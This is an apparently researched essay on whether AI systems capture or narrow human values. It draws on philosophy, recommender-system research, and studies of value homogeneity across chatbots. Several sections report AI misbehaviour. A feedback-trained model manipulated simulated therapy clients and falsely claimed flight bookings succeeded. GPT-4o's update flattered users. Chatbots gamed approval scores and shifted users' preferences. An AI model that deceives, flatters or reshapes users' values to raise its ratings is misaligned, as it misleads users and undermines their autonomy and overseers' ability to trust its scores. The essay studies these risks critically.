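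In *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, Rand describes an experiment with 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. After a debunking dialogue with an AI, belief in the theory fell, and those who had begun with an unfavourable view of Jews viewed them more favourably. This is the experiment closest to values, since hostility towards a group is nearer to a value than a belief about an election is. The result suggests that some objectionable attitudes rest partly on false beliefs and weaken when those beliefs do.

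The same technique can also spread falsehood. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants discussed a theory they were unsure about with an AI instructed to argue either for or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it, although instructing it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies. If millions of people came to agree after talking to the same AI, their agreement would be evidence of progress only to the extent that the AI had been honest and its information was good. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) points out that some events really are conspiracies, and that in those cases one should hope debunking fails.

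### Why disagreement may be worth keeping

Mill's case for dissent begins from human fallibility. The accepted opinion may be false, and even when it isn't, it is usually only part of the truth. Mill thought Rousseau was further from the truth overall than his eighteenth-century opponents, who admired civilisation. But Rousseau was still worth hearing because he saw the value of a simple life and the hypocrisy of polite society, which they had missed.

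Mill also worried that once everyone accepts a true belief, people no longer have to defend it, so they forget the reasons for it and eventually what it means. His example was the Christians of his day, who sincerely professed that the poor are blessed but lived by the customs of their class. He thought people could keep understanding a true belief without anyone remaining in error, and he wanted teachers to invent a substitute for real opponents. Socrates had provided one by questioning people until they saw that they did not understand their own opinions. A chatbot that argued the other side well might serve this purpose, though only for users who wanted the argument.

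Mill extended his case for diversity of opinion to ways of life. Because people are fallible, he argued, they should be free to try different "experiments of living" and find out in practice which are good, so long as they do not injure others. Custom preserves evidence about what has worked, but the experience behind it may be narrow, misread or wrong for a particular person. If every adult child with an ailing parent took the same advice from the same chatbot, nobody would learn how other care arrangements turn out.

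Mill's optimism about agreement is consistent with this because he cared how people reached it. He thought unity of opinion was not desirable unless it came from "the fullest and freest comparison of opposite opinions".

A more recent argument starts from *moral uncertainty*, the idea that people should give some probability to moral views other than their own. Suppose a society faces ten separate moral questions and has a 90% chance of being right about each. Its chance of being right about all ten is only about 35%. If it made its present answers permanent, it would probably make at least one serious mistake permanent, even though it was right to be confident about each answer individually.

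MacAskill calls this danger *value lock-in*. He points to ancient China, where many schools of thought competed until the Han dynasty adopted Confucianism, which stayed dominant for most of two thousand years before it weakened. Advanced AI could make a set of values last much longer, because an AI system does not die and its owners can copy its goals exactly from one machine to the next. MacAskill argues that most earlier civilisations, given this ability, would have locked in slavery and the subjection of women. He favours a "morally exploratory" world, in which different cultures and political systems survive long enough for people to learn from them.

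Keeping moral questions open can prolong the harm that current practices do. In 1800, for example, another century of debate before abolition would have meant another century of slavery. But MacAskill objects to making values irreversible, and a country can ban a practice at once while leaving its citizens free to argue against the ban. He also accepts that a society might have to lock in a few things, such as free speech and limits on political power, to stop anyone from locking in everything else, but choosing those exceptions already means settling some values.

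The economist Robin Hanson worries more about cultural decay than about error. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and other essays, he treats culture as evolving. Groups vary in their norms, those with harmful norms shrink or copy their neighbours, and useful norms spread even if no one understands why they work. This requires many separate cultures and real consequences for failure. A few centuries ago the world had thousands of peasant cultures that famine, disease and war tested constantly. Hanson argues that trade, travel and mass media have since merged most of them into nearly a single world culture, while wealth and peace have removed most of the tests. Norms still change, perhaps faster than ever, but selection no longer weeds out the harmful changes.

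Falling birth rates are Hanson's main example. More than half of the world's countries now have fewer than about 2.1 births per woman, the rate that keeps a population stable without migration. If all societies adopt the norms that lead to small families, no large culture will remain to show what the alternative would have been. Hanson contrasts societies with companies. Corporate cultures also drift, but there are many of them, and companies whose cultures drift badly go out of business.

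This argument has two difficulties. First, national values moved apart between 1981 and 2022 on most of the questions Jackson and Medvedev studied, so the world has more variety left than the phrase "world culture" suggests. Hanson could answer that modern countries are still very alike compared with the peasant cultures they replaced, which no survey recorded. Second, selection favours whatever survives and spreads, as slaveholding empires did for thousands of years. Losing cultural selection might make a civilisation less likely to survive and still be good for many of the people in it.

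### What diversity does for a group's accuracy

The economist Scott Page gave a mathematical argument for diversity in *The Difference* (2007). His *diversity prediction theorem* applies when a group estimates a number by averaging its members' guesses. The squared error of the group's estimate equals the members' average squared error minus the diversity of their guesses, which is the average squared distance of the guesses from the group's estimate.

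Suppose the true number is 10 and two people guess 8 and 14. Their average is 11, so the group's squared error is 1. Their individual squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Each guess is 3 away from 11, so the diversity is 9, and 1 = 10 − 9. The group's squared error is much smaller than its members' average because one guess is too low and the other too high.

This does not mean the group would do worse if its members agreed. If the two people talked and both settled on 11, diversity would fall from 9 to 0 and the average individual error from 10 to 1, leaving the group's error at 1. If they both settled on 14, the group's error would rise to 16, so the effect of agreeing depends on where they converge. Diversity is useful because different people tend to make different mistakes. If two people both guess 11, a third who guesses 8 is further from the truth than either of them but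 brings the group's average to 10, the true value.

The same algebra produced the variance floor for a single AI policy. Disagreement raised that floor because success was measured against each person's own wish. Here everyone is measured against the same true number, so opposite mistakes cancel out.

The theorem's application to values therefore depends partly on whether moral questions have correct answers that do not depend on what people want. If they do, diversity could help a society find them, but only if people's errors differ. Averaging opinions about slavery in 1700 would have given a bad answer, because most people whose opinions counted were wrong in the same direction. If moral questions have no such answers, opinions about them cannot be in error in the theorem's sense. Even if moral truth exists, averaging one person's sense of family duty with another's would require a common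 scale, and nobody could check the result as they could check a guess about a number.

Sourati and colleagues cite a related result, from a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Page, for the claim that diversity sustains a group's ability to solve problems. Hong and Page showed that, under certain conditions, a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals, who tend to get stuck in the same places. Their problem-solvers search in different ways but agree completely on what counts as a better solution. The result is a reason to preserve different ways of thinking among people who share a goal, and Page warned in *The Difference* that differences in people's basic goals can make collective decisions harder. Mill's experiments and MacAskill's worry about permanent mistakes are better arguments for diversity of values than either theorem.

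### Coordination, and whether informed people would agree

Those who welcome convergence can reply that a society has to act as well as explore. Tessler and colleagues describe agreement as a prerequisite for collective action, and deep conflicts of value have contributed to many wars. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* gives a more everyday example. In the early 2000s, Americans began to argue over how to share out scarce donor kidneys, and whether the rules treated older patients and different groups fairly. After a 20-year process that included long public consultation, officials adopted a formula that weighs ten factors, and both doctors and patient groups praised it.

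But the participants needed a rule they could all accept, and patients and doctors could accept one without sharing a view of fairness. Tessler and colleagues likewise say that people may endorse a group statement because they think the process was fair, even if the statement does not fully match their own opinion. AI can help with this kind of agreement too. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online political conversation an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. Their conversation partners rated the exchange more highly, and both people became more willing to let opponents express and advocate their views, though neither changed their policy positions.

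Similar values do not guarantee peace either. In an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of two complete egoists, Bob and Sally. They have the same kind of values, but they are in total conflict because each wants everything for themselves. Two siblings who both put their careers first may fight harder over their father's care than they would if one of them wanted to do it.

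Carlsmith also questions whether people would converge if they knew more and reflected for longer. He calls the idea a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". People who hold different moral theories mostly agree about familiar cases, such as whether to steal from the poor, because they built their theories to fit those cases. They disagree when they apply the theories consistently to unfamiliar and extreme cases. A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness as possible, while a negative utilitarian cares only about reducing suffering. Both might give to the same charity today, but if each had complete control of the future, the classical utilitarian would fill it with happy beings and the negative utilitarian might prefer a future with no beings in it.

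Carlsmith applies to humans a related point that Yudkowsky has made about AI systems. Someone with a false belief about the world will make predictions that fail, and the failures push her towards the truth. Her basic goals are not tested in this way, so two people can both reflect carefully, make no factual mistakes and still want different things. Carlsmith does not think this makes most people dangerous to one another, and he expects many humans would shape the future far better than an AI with alien goals would.

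The experiments fit this distinction between beliefs and goals, although they did not set out to test it. Factual evidence changed people's views a lot on conspiracy theories, which are questions of fact. A few rounds of mediated discussion changed views less on public policy and not at all on Brexit. Coherent extrapolated volition could still work despite such disagreement, because it acts only where people's informed wishes would agree. How much it could do would depend on how much they would agree on.

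So the slavery example best supports convergence if much of the support for slavery rested on false beliefs about the people it harmed, or on a refusal to hear from them. Many present disagreements also involve such mistakes, and an honest AI that corrected them would make people more alike for good reasons. Other disagreements would remain, since the woman and her brother might learn from a doctor exactly how much care their father needs and still differ about who should give up a job to provide it.

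## The view that the system would be capturing its own target

The woman and her brother might come to agree because a doctor told them both the same facts, or because the chatbot they both use has shaped them into people who are easier to please. Those who regard convergence caused by AI as capture worry about the second possibility.

They argue that training can reward an AI system for changing what people want. Developers score the system by people's approval, which they measure through labellers' rankings, thumbs-up ratings or clicks. The system can raise its score by giving people more of what they already want, or by changing what they want to match what it already provides. Training that rewards a high score therefore rewards both.

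The example of two groups who want policies at +1 and −1 shows how misleading the score can be. With the policy at 0, the average loss is 1. If the system moves everyone's values to 0, the measured loss falls to 0, but by their original values it is still 1, because the policy hasn't moved. If the system instead moves everyone to +1 and adopts that policy, the measured loss is again 0, but by the original values it rises to 2, because half the people lose nothing and the other half, now two units from what they first wanted, lose 4 each.

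| What people end up wanting | Policy | Loss by their new values | Loss by their original values |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1, as before | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone wants 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone wants +1 | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| Everyone wants +3 | +3 | 0 | 10 |

A company that measured only current satisfaction could not tell the last three rows apart. Its measure would not give higher scores to destinations closer to what people once wanted, so the outcome would depend on where people were easiest to lead.

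### Predictable users and hidden incentives

The best-known version of the argument concerns social media. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, claimed that a feed built to maximize clicks learns what its users like and also learns to change them so that their clicks become easier to predict. He argued that this may push users towards extremes, because people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. Russell repeats the claim in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* and suggests that the effect may be adding to polarization in many countries.

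If a system does capture its own target, it does not always make people more alike. A system that follows one policy for everybody performs better when people converge. A feed shows each user different posts, so it performs better when each user becomes predictable, and a committed socialist and a committed nationalist can both be very predictable.

Russell's evidence for this claim is thin. The essay cites a 2019 *Wired* article that he co-wrote. A simpler explanation for extreme posts in feeds is that people click on them straight away. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know whether the algorithm would still choose those posts if they had no effect on what users did later. Even good measurements of how feeds have changed people's opinions would not settle this, since a feed can change people's opinions without the change leading to more clicks.

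In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small artificial systems in which researchers can answer the question. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, such as who visits a news site or what those visitors like. An incentive to cause such a change is *present* if the change would raise the algorithm's score. A present incentive is *hidden* if the algorithm would not learn to exploit it however long it trained, and *revealed* otherwise.

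In one of their tests, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the program guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. A high guess lowers accuracy now but raises it later, just as a news site might accept that readers will ignore a few stories while their tastes change.

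Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never exploited this. Many did after the researchers added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that had made their own task easier scored well, so they were kept.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Seeing a story made users more interested in its topic, and users who did not care for the top story became less likely to come back. The researchers built these effects in, so the simulation is not evidence that real readers behave this way. It does show that the training method matters, because users' interests changed faster and further with population-based training. Among programs that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way also changed their users more than equally accurate, ordinarily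 trained programs.

The simulated site typically ended up with a single type of user, partly because the others had left. So a company's audience can become more uniform while the population stays as varied as before.

These experiments kept the same goal and changed only the training method. Many companies manually do something similar to population-based training when they try several versions of a product on users and keep the one with the best results. If the trial lasts long enough for users to change, this selection could favour versions that change them, even if nobody trained any version to do so.

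As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each program to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another program benefited from any changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

### An AI that learns what people value

A more capable AI might try to work out people's values instead of counting their clicks. Russell proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines would start out uncertain about those preferences and learn about them from human behaviour. One problem he lists as unsolved is how to ensure that such machines have no incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

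Roger Dearnaley, who writes on AI alignment, argues that an AI whose goal is to optimize the world according to human values, whatever they are, would not protect those values from change in the way intelligent agents are often expected to protect their own goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because he does not want people to be killed. But when human values change, the AI's goal stays the same, just as someone who wants to wear the latest fashions keeps that goal while replacing her whole wardrobe.

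Such an AI would have no reason to preserve people's current values, and some reason to steer people towards values that are simple, well understood and easy to satisfy. The extreme case is wireheading, in which people want only direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres.

Dearnaley thinks diversity currently offers some protection against capture. People's values depend on how and where they grew up, and averaging over many cultures partly cancels out these influences. As cultures merge, the influences cancel less, and the average becomes easier to push in one direction. Narrowing would therefore be an effect of capture that also makes later capture easier.

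Nobody knows how far an AI could shift human values. Dearnaley argues that it would have at least the methods that human societies and religions have used, and he notes that a few religious groups discouraged sex so successfully that they almost died out.

### Which version of a person should judge?

Designers might hope to remove the incentive by specifying whether to count a person's approval from before the AI influenced her, from afterwards, or from some point in between. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight such rules in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and found flaws in all of them.

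Carroll and colleagues extend a standard model of decisions over time, which has four parts: the possible situations, the available actions, the chance that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward for each step. They add the person's *cognitive state*, meaning anything that affects how she judges things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move her from one state to another. The same event can therefore be worth different amounts to her in different cognitive states.

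In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first he rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates them at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the highest-scoring plan is to convert him. Bob would originally have wanted the system to do nothing, but once converted he wants it to keep showing him the theories.

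We can't tell from the mathematics which Bob is right. The same numbers could describe a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves all the later ones, and most people would be glad somebody made him start.

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system converts Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| The person at the end | The system converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
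| The person at the start | Her first values become locked in, and the system may still change her |
| The person as she would have become without the AI | The AI cannot help her improve on that path, and may still change her |
| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves the development of her values unaltered | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | The system may use influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
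| One version of her, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version of her, all of whom must prefer the AI's conduct to its doing nothing | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

Carroll and colleagues compare feeds trained to maximize clicks over time to the first rule, because each click records what the user wants at that moment. They compare RLHF as Ouyang and colleagues practised it to the second rule, because labellers judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

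Judging losses by a person's original values, as the first table does, can entrench those values, even though it seems the obvious way to rule out influence. If a system learns Bob's values when he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will work to keep him one, even if he later has doubts. Retraining the system on his new opinions would not necessarily help, because by then he may only repeat that he wants more of the same.

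An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows that this rule can also lead the system to change people. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that served this ambition would encourage him until he became one. He would then hate the life, rating it −10 per step, but the AI would keep encouraging him because his earlier self wanted to be a poet.

Original values can also be bad. Abolition was a loss by the values of people who approved of slavery. The rise from 1 to 2 in the two-group example therefore proves that a perfect score can hide a large departure from what people originally wanted, but it doesn't prove that the departure was wrong.

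Designers also cannot solve the problem by choosing how far ahead the system plans. Changing someone often lowers the system's reward at first, and a longer plan leaves more time to make up the loss. Carroll and colleagues studied a class of cases with two reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. They proved that if the changed person gives higher rewards on average, a system that adds up ratings as they come has an incentive to change him whenever it plans far enough ahead. But a system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click at first and then loses the user's trust. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this.

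Carroll and colleagues devised the last rule in the table themselves. It allows the AI to influence someone only if every version of that person would be at least as well off as if the AI had done nothing. In Bob's case, the only option that meets this condition is to do nothing.

With the two groups, however, this cautious rule would allow complete narrowing. Suppose that doing nothing means keeping the policy at 0 and leaving people alone. The rule forbids moving everyone to +1, because the original population's loss would rise from 1 to 2. But it allows moving everyone to 0, because the policy doesn't change and the loss doesn't rise for any version of the population. The rule would forbid moving everyone to 0 only if people's reward functions also included a dislike of being changed. The model can represent such a dislike only indirectly, which Carroll and colleagues list as one of its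 limitations.

They conclude that designers will have to either build systems that do too little or make difficult moral judgements about which influence is acceptable. A 2026 paper by Kanwal and Tran, cited by Tomašev and colleagues, argues that alignment itself should be understood as regulating how AI influences the development of human preferences.

### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers and economists met a version of this problem long before AI. An *adaptive preference* is one a person forms by adjusting to what is available rather than by judging what is good. The philosopher Jon Elster made the idea well known in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster did not object to people deliberately training themselves to want what they can have, but the fox's preference changes without his noticing, as a way of escaping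 frustration. If satisfying wants is all that matters, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he no longer wants them. Elster thought this was a serious problem for any theory that judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants.

The economist Amartya Sen saw the same problem in measures of poverty. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only about one widow in forty did. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, and Sen concluded that they had learned to expect so little that they no longer thought of their condition as bad health.

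In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for decades. The men earned more and, unlike the women, could be promoted to better work, but Jayamma did not complain or think this was wrong.

A satisfaction survey would have recorded the widows as healthy and Jayamma as content with her pay. Sen and Nussbaum therefore proposed judging people's lives by what they are actually able to do and be. Nussbaum listed ten essential capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's environment. Sen declined to endorse a fixed list. An AI developer who adopted either approach would at least have evidence that did not come from users' ratings.

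An AI system could produce adaptive preferences without persuading anyone. Suppose every chatbot answers questions about an ailing parent with the same cautious list of options. At first users find the list useless and rate it poorly. A few years later they have stopped expecting advice that fits their own family, and they rate the same list highly. The ratings have improved and users are more alike in what they ask for, but the advice is no better.

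Some adaptive preferences are sensible. A dancer who injures her knee and comes to love teaching has adjusted to what was available, and few people would call her deluded. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are rational, and that the test is whether the person endorses them on reflection. This test becomes harder to apply if the person reflects by talking with the system that shaped the preference.

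### Objections to the argument

Parents, teachers and friends also change people's values. If an AI captures its users whenever it changes their values, then every good school captures its pupils. Defenders of the argument mostly accept that influence can be good. Krueger and colleagues say they do not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the whole purpose of a therapy chatbot is to influence people. They object that approval scores cannot be used to tell good influence from bad, and most schools likewise do not judge their teaching by their pupils' satisfaction alone.

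*Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that people's preferences naturally change and proposes limits on how much of the change a system may cause. One caps the total shift in a person's preferences over a period, and another caps the shift at each step. The right comparison depends on the setting. In education, for example, one might compare an AI tutor's influence with a human tutor's.

Such limits would catch a system that transformed a few people, but they would not protect diversity. If each person may move by at most half a unit, the two groups can still halve the distance between them, which lowers the measured loss without any change to the policy. The limits would also block a single excellent argument that changed someone's mind completely. Deciding which changes are acceptable requires criteria other than their size.

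A second objection is that nobody has unmodified values to compare modified ones with. Dearnaley sees the appeal of telling AI systems to leave human values alone, for the same reason that someone who steers by a magnetic compass should not drive a vehicle with a strong magnetic field of its own. But he cannot find a satisfactory baseline. People who grew up in the conditions in which humans evolved would have no views on most modern questions. The values of the late 2020s, just before the arrival of much more capable AI, would be well documented but naive about later technologies. The values people would have had if AI had never affected them are probably unknowable, because the existence of AI changes people. Chess programs, for example, have already changed how people think about chess.

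This is a strong objection to the idea of pure human values, but the argument about capture does not depend on that idea. It requires only an estimate of what one system changed, which researchers could get by giving a chatbot to some randomly chosen people and not to others. Such experiments are feasible for one product over a few months, but become much harder once nearly everyone uses similar systems or talks every day to people who do. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers should be more careful about influence where it is especially hard to say what would have happened without the system.

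It also matters whether training rewarded the narrowing or only caused it. If millions of people take advice from one chatbot, they may grow more alike even though their agreement never raised its training score. The size of that side effect depends on how people ordinarily use the chatbot. If agreement does raise the score, further training will select for more effective ways of producing it, and the effect should grow as systems become more capable. A company could remove the reward by changing its training, but it would have to notice a side effect before it could address it.

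However, the difference matters much less for judging the system. In the two-group example, the measured loss falls to 0 when everyone moves to 0, regardless of why they moved. A developer who took the new score as proof of better alignment would be wrong in either case.

### What trained systems have done

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training on user approval leads to manipulation. The researchers trained a small language model on feedback from users simulated by other language models. The model had already been safety-trained and at first behaved well in almost all of their scenarios. Within a few rounds, it encouraged simulated therapy clients to take drugs and told customers it had booked their flights when the booking had failed.

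The scenario closest to capture involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The researchers designed the scenario so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The model thus raised its later ratings by changing what users did and how they felt. Williams and colleagues describe this set-up as unrealistic, and all their users were simulated, so the experiment shows only that training can find such strategies when they raise ratings.

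In the therapy scenario, the model learned to manipulate users even when only 2% of them were easily led. It recognized those users from their background details and treated the others properly. Adding safety examples to the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to stop the harmful behavior. Using another AI to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

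*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from real users. It describes how Meta trained a chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, the heart symbols that users attach to about one message in a thousand. In a live test, the most heavily trained version received 28% more of them than the ordinary version, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers pushed the training too far, the model began to end its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because people often use a heart to close a friendly conversation. This games the score, but it does not require any change in what users value.

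OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update made one of its ChatGPT models, GPT-4o, flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users in a small trial seemed to like it. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI could see its mistake because its written standard for the model's behavior discouraged sycophancy whether or not users enjoyed it.

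Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorting beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In conversations that risked distorting value judgements, users typically asked who was right in a quarrel or whether a partner was treating them badly. Claude gave confident verdicts, and users seldom pushed back.

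In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that trained on these ratings alone would therefore reward such conversations. Users who had apparently acted against their own values on Claude's advice, and who often said they regretted it, gave ratings well below average. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, as one would expect if they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false.

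Companies do not have to train on raw ratings, and Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model of the kind Anthropic uses, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to elicit problematic behaviour. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share that encouraged users to hand over their judgement. On this evidence, the reward model neither increases nor reduces Claude's tendency to take over people's judgements.

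The study found no case in which Claude had clearly distorted a user's value judgements. But it could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values have changed may not recognise any harm. There is good evidence that training on approval teaches models to flatter and mislead, but the evidence that a model can gain by changing the people who rate it so far comes only from simulations.

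Most of the influence in these studies also wouldn't make people more alike. A chatbot that tells the woman she is right to keep her job, and tells her brother he is right to resent it, drives them further apart. The moral verdicts may be an exception, because many people bring their quarrels to the same few models. But those verdicts would make users more alike only if the models gave similar verdicts on similar cases, whoever was asking.

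## Do AI models share one narrow set of values?

Rival chatbots can make their users' values more alike only if the chatbots themselves have similar values. If a woman's chatbot favoured ambition and her brother's, from another company, favoured family duty, using them would not make the siblings' values more alike.

### How alike the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) collected about 26,000 real chatbot requests that have no single right answer, such as requests for slogans and stories. They took 100 of these, collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, even though the researchers had set the models to choose their words with a good deal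 of randomness.

Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both models used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe some iPhone cases. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

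These scores are hard to interpret without a comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues note that this only illustrates the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses the original answers to make a more demanding comparison, between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. Such pairs typically score about 0.7, because a shared topic, length and tone already make two texts alike.

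| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| To different requests | 0.05% |
| To the same request, with different ideas | 20% to 32% |
| To the same request, whatever the ideas | 61% |

Much of the similarity thus comes from answering the same request, but not all of it. The concentration can be strong. When asked for a metaphor about time, models compared time to a river in 90% of the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, and in about 80% of those the researchers collected from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

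Nobody knows how often people would choose the river. The comparison goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so the models may be faithfully reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial to collect human answers, but dropped it because they suspected that most participants had used a language model.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) looked at facts instead of ideas in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study led from the University of Copenhagen. They tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, giving each model 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They then split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

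Their score for a model is the number of equally common claims that would have as much variety as the model's claims. A model that made four claims equally often would score 4. A model that made one claim 97% of the time and three others 1% of the time each would score about 1.2.

Newer models scored higher for variety than older ones in every family except Qwen, which counts against the idea that models are bound to become narrower. The most varied model, GPT-5, scored 2,621, about 16% less than the 3,110 scored by the top 40 Google results for each topic. (The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), puts GPT-5 18.7% lower, but that figure is how much higher the search results scored than GPT-5.) The true gap is probably larger, because the method understated the variety of the search results. But few people read 40 web pages on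 a topic, so the comparison better reflects what a whole population could come across than what one reader learns.

Letting a model look up web pages made its answers more varied. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more of their training text. Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims about particular countries with Wikipedia articles. For five of eight countries, the models' English answers reflected the English article significantly more than the local-language one. No country showed a significant difference in the other direction.

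### Which values the models favour

Early studies of models' values compared the models' answers with opinion polls. In 2023, for instance, Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off Americans. Those models are now several generations old.

Many later studies use the World Values Survey's culture map, which places countries along two axes. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy. According to *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), a country's position depends on ten indicators, including its people's trust in others, national pride and views on abortion.

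*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of this kind, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Researchers at Meta led the study. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as for writing help or travel tips, and picked the best of four answers to each. The researchers had chosen three of the answers to express different values. For example, one answer to a grieving person might offer comfort from their faith, while another might remind them that healing takes time. The team then had 21 models answer the same requests freely and used another model to judge which values their answers expressed.

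People in all five countries were spread widely around the middle of both axes. In English, all 21 models fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people had scores at least as secular and self-expressive as the models' lowest.

Part of the spread among people must be due to chance, because each person's position is based on roughly seven choices per axis, while each model's is based on all the relevant requests. But chance would scatter people in every direction, so it cannot explain why all the models are on one side of the human average.

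Asking models the survey questions directly gives similar results, although the method is less reliable. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, tested small versions of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. All three fell in the Western part of the map, but they often gave noncommittal answers or none. About 40% of Qwen's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10, and Llama refused to answer up to 30% of the questions.

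The researchers therefore rewrote the questions as dilemmas with two options, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with days off that staff could choose. They measured the probability that each model gave to each option instead of reading its written replies. By this measure, the models were even more secular and self-expressive, so evasive answers cannot fully explain their position.

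*Growth First, Care Second?* used 5,728 dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit about careers, friendships and relationships, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers sorted the 2,288 values into four groups. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash then each chose one option in every dilemma.

The researchers calculated how often each group of values won against each of the other three, and averaged the results. "Benevolence and connection" came last for all three models. "Exploration and growth" beat it significantly overall and in nearly every forum for every model. A model with this tendency would be more likely to tell the woman to keep her job abroad than to go home to her father.

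However, the study did not compare the models with people, so it does not show that the models give less weight to relationships than people do. People also tend to ask strangers for advice about a relationship when it is going badly. If the option labelled "connection" often meant staying with an unkind friend, most human advisers might have rejected it too.

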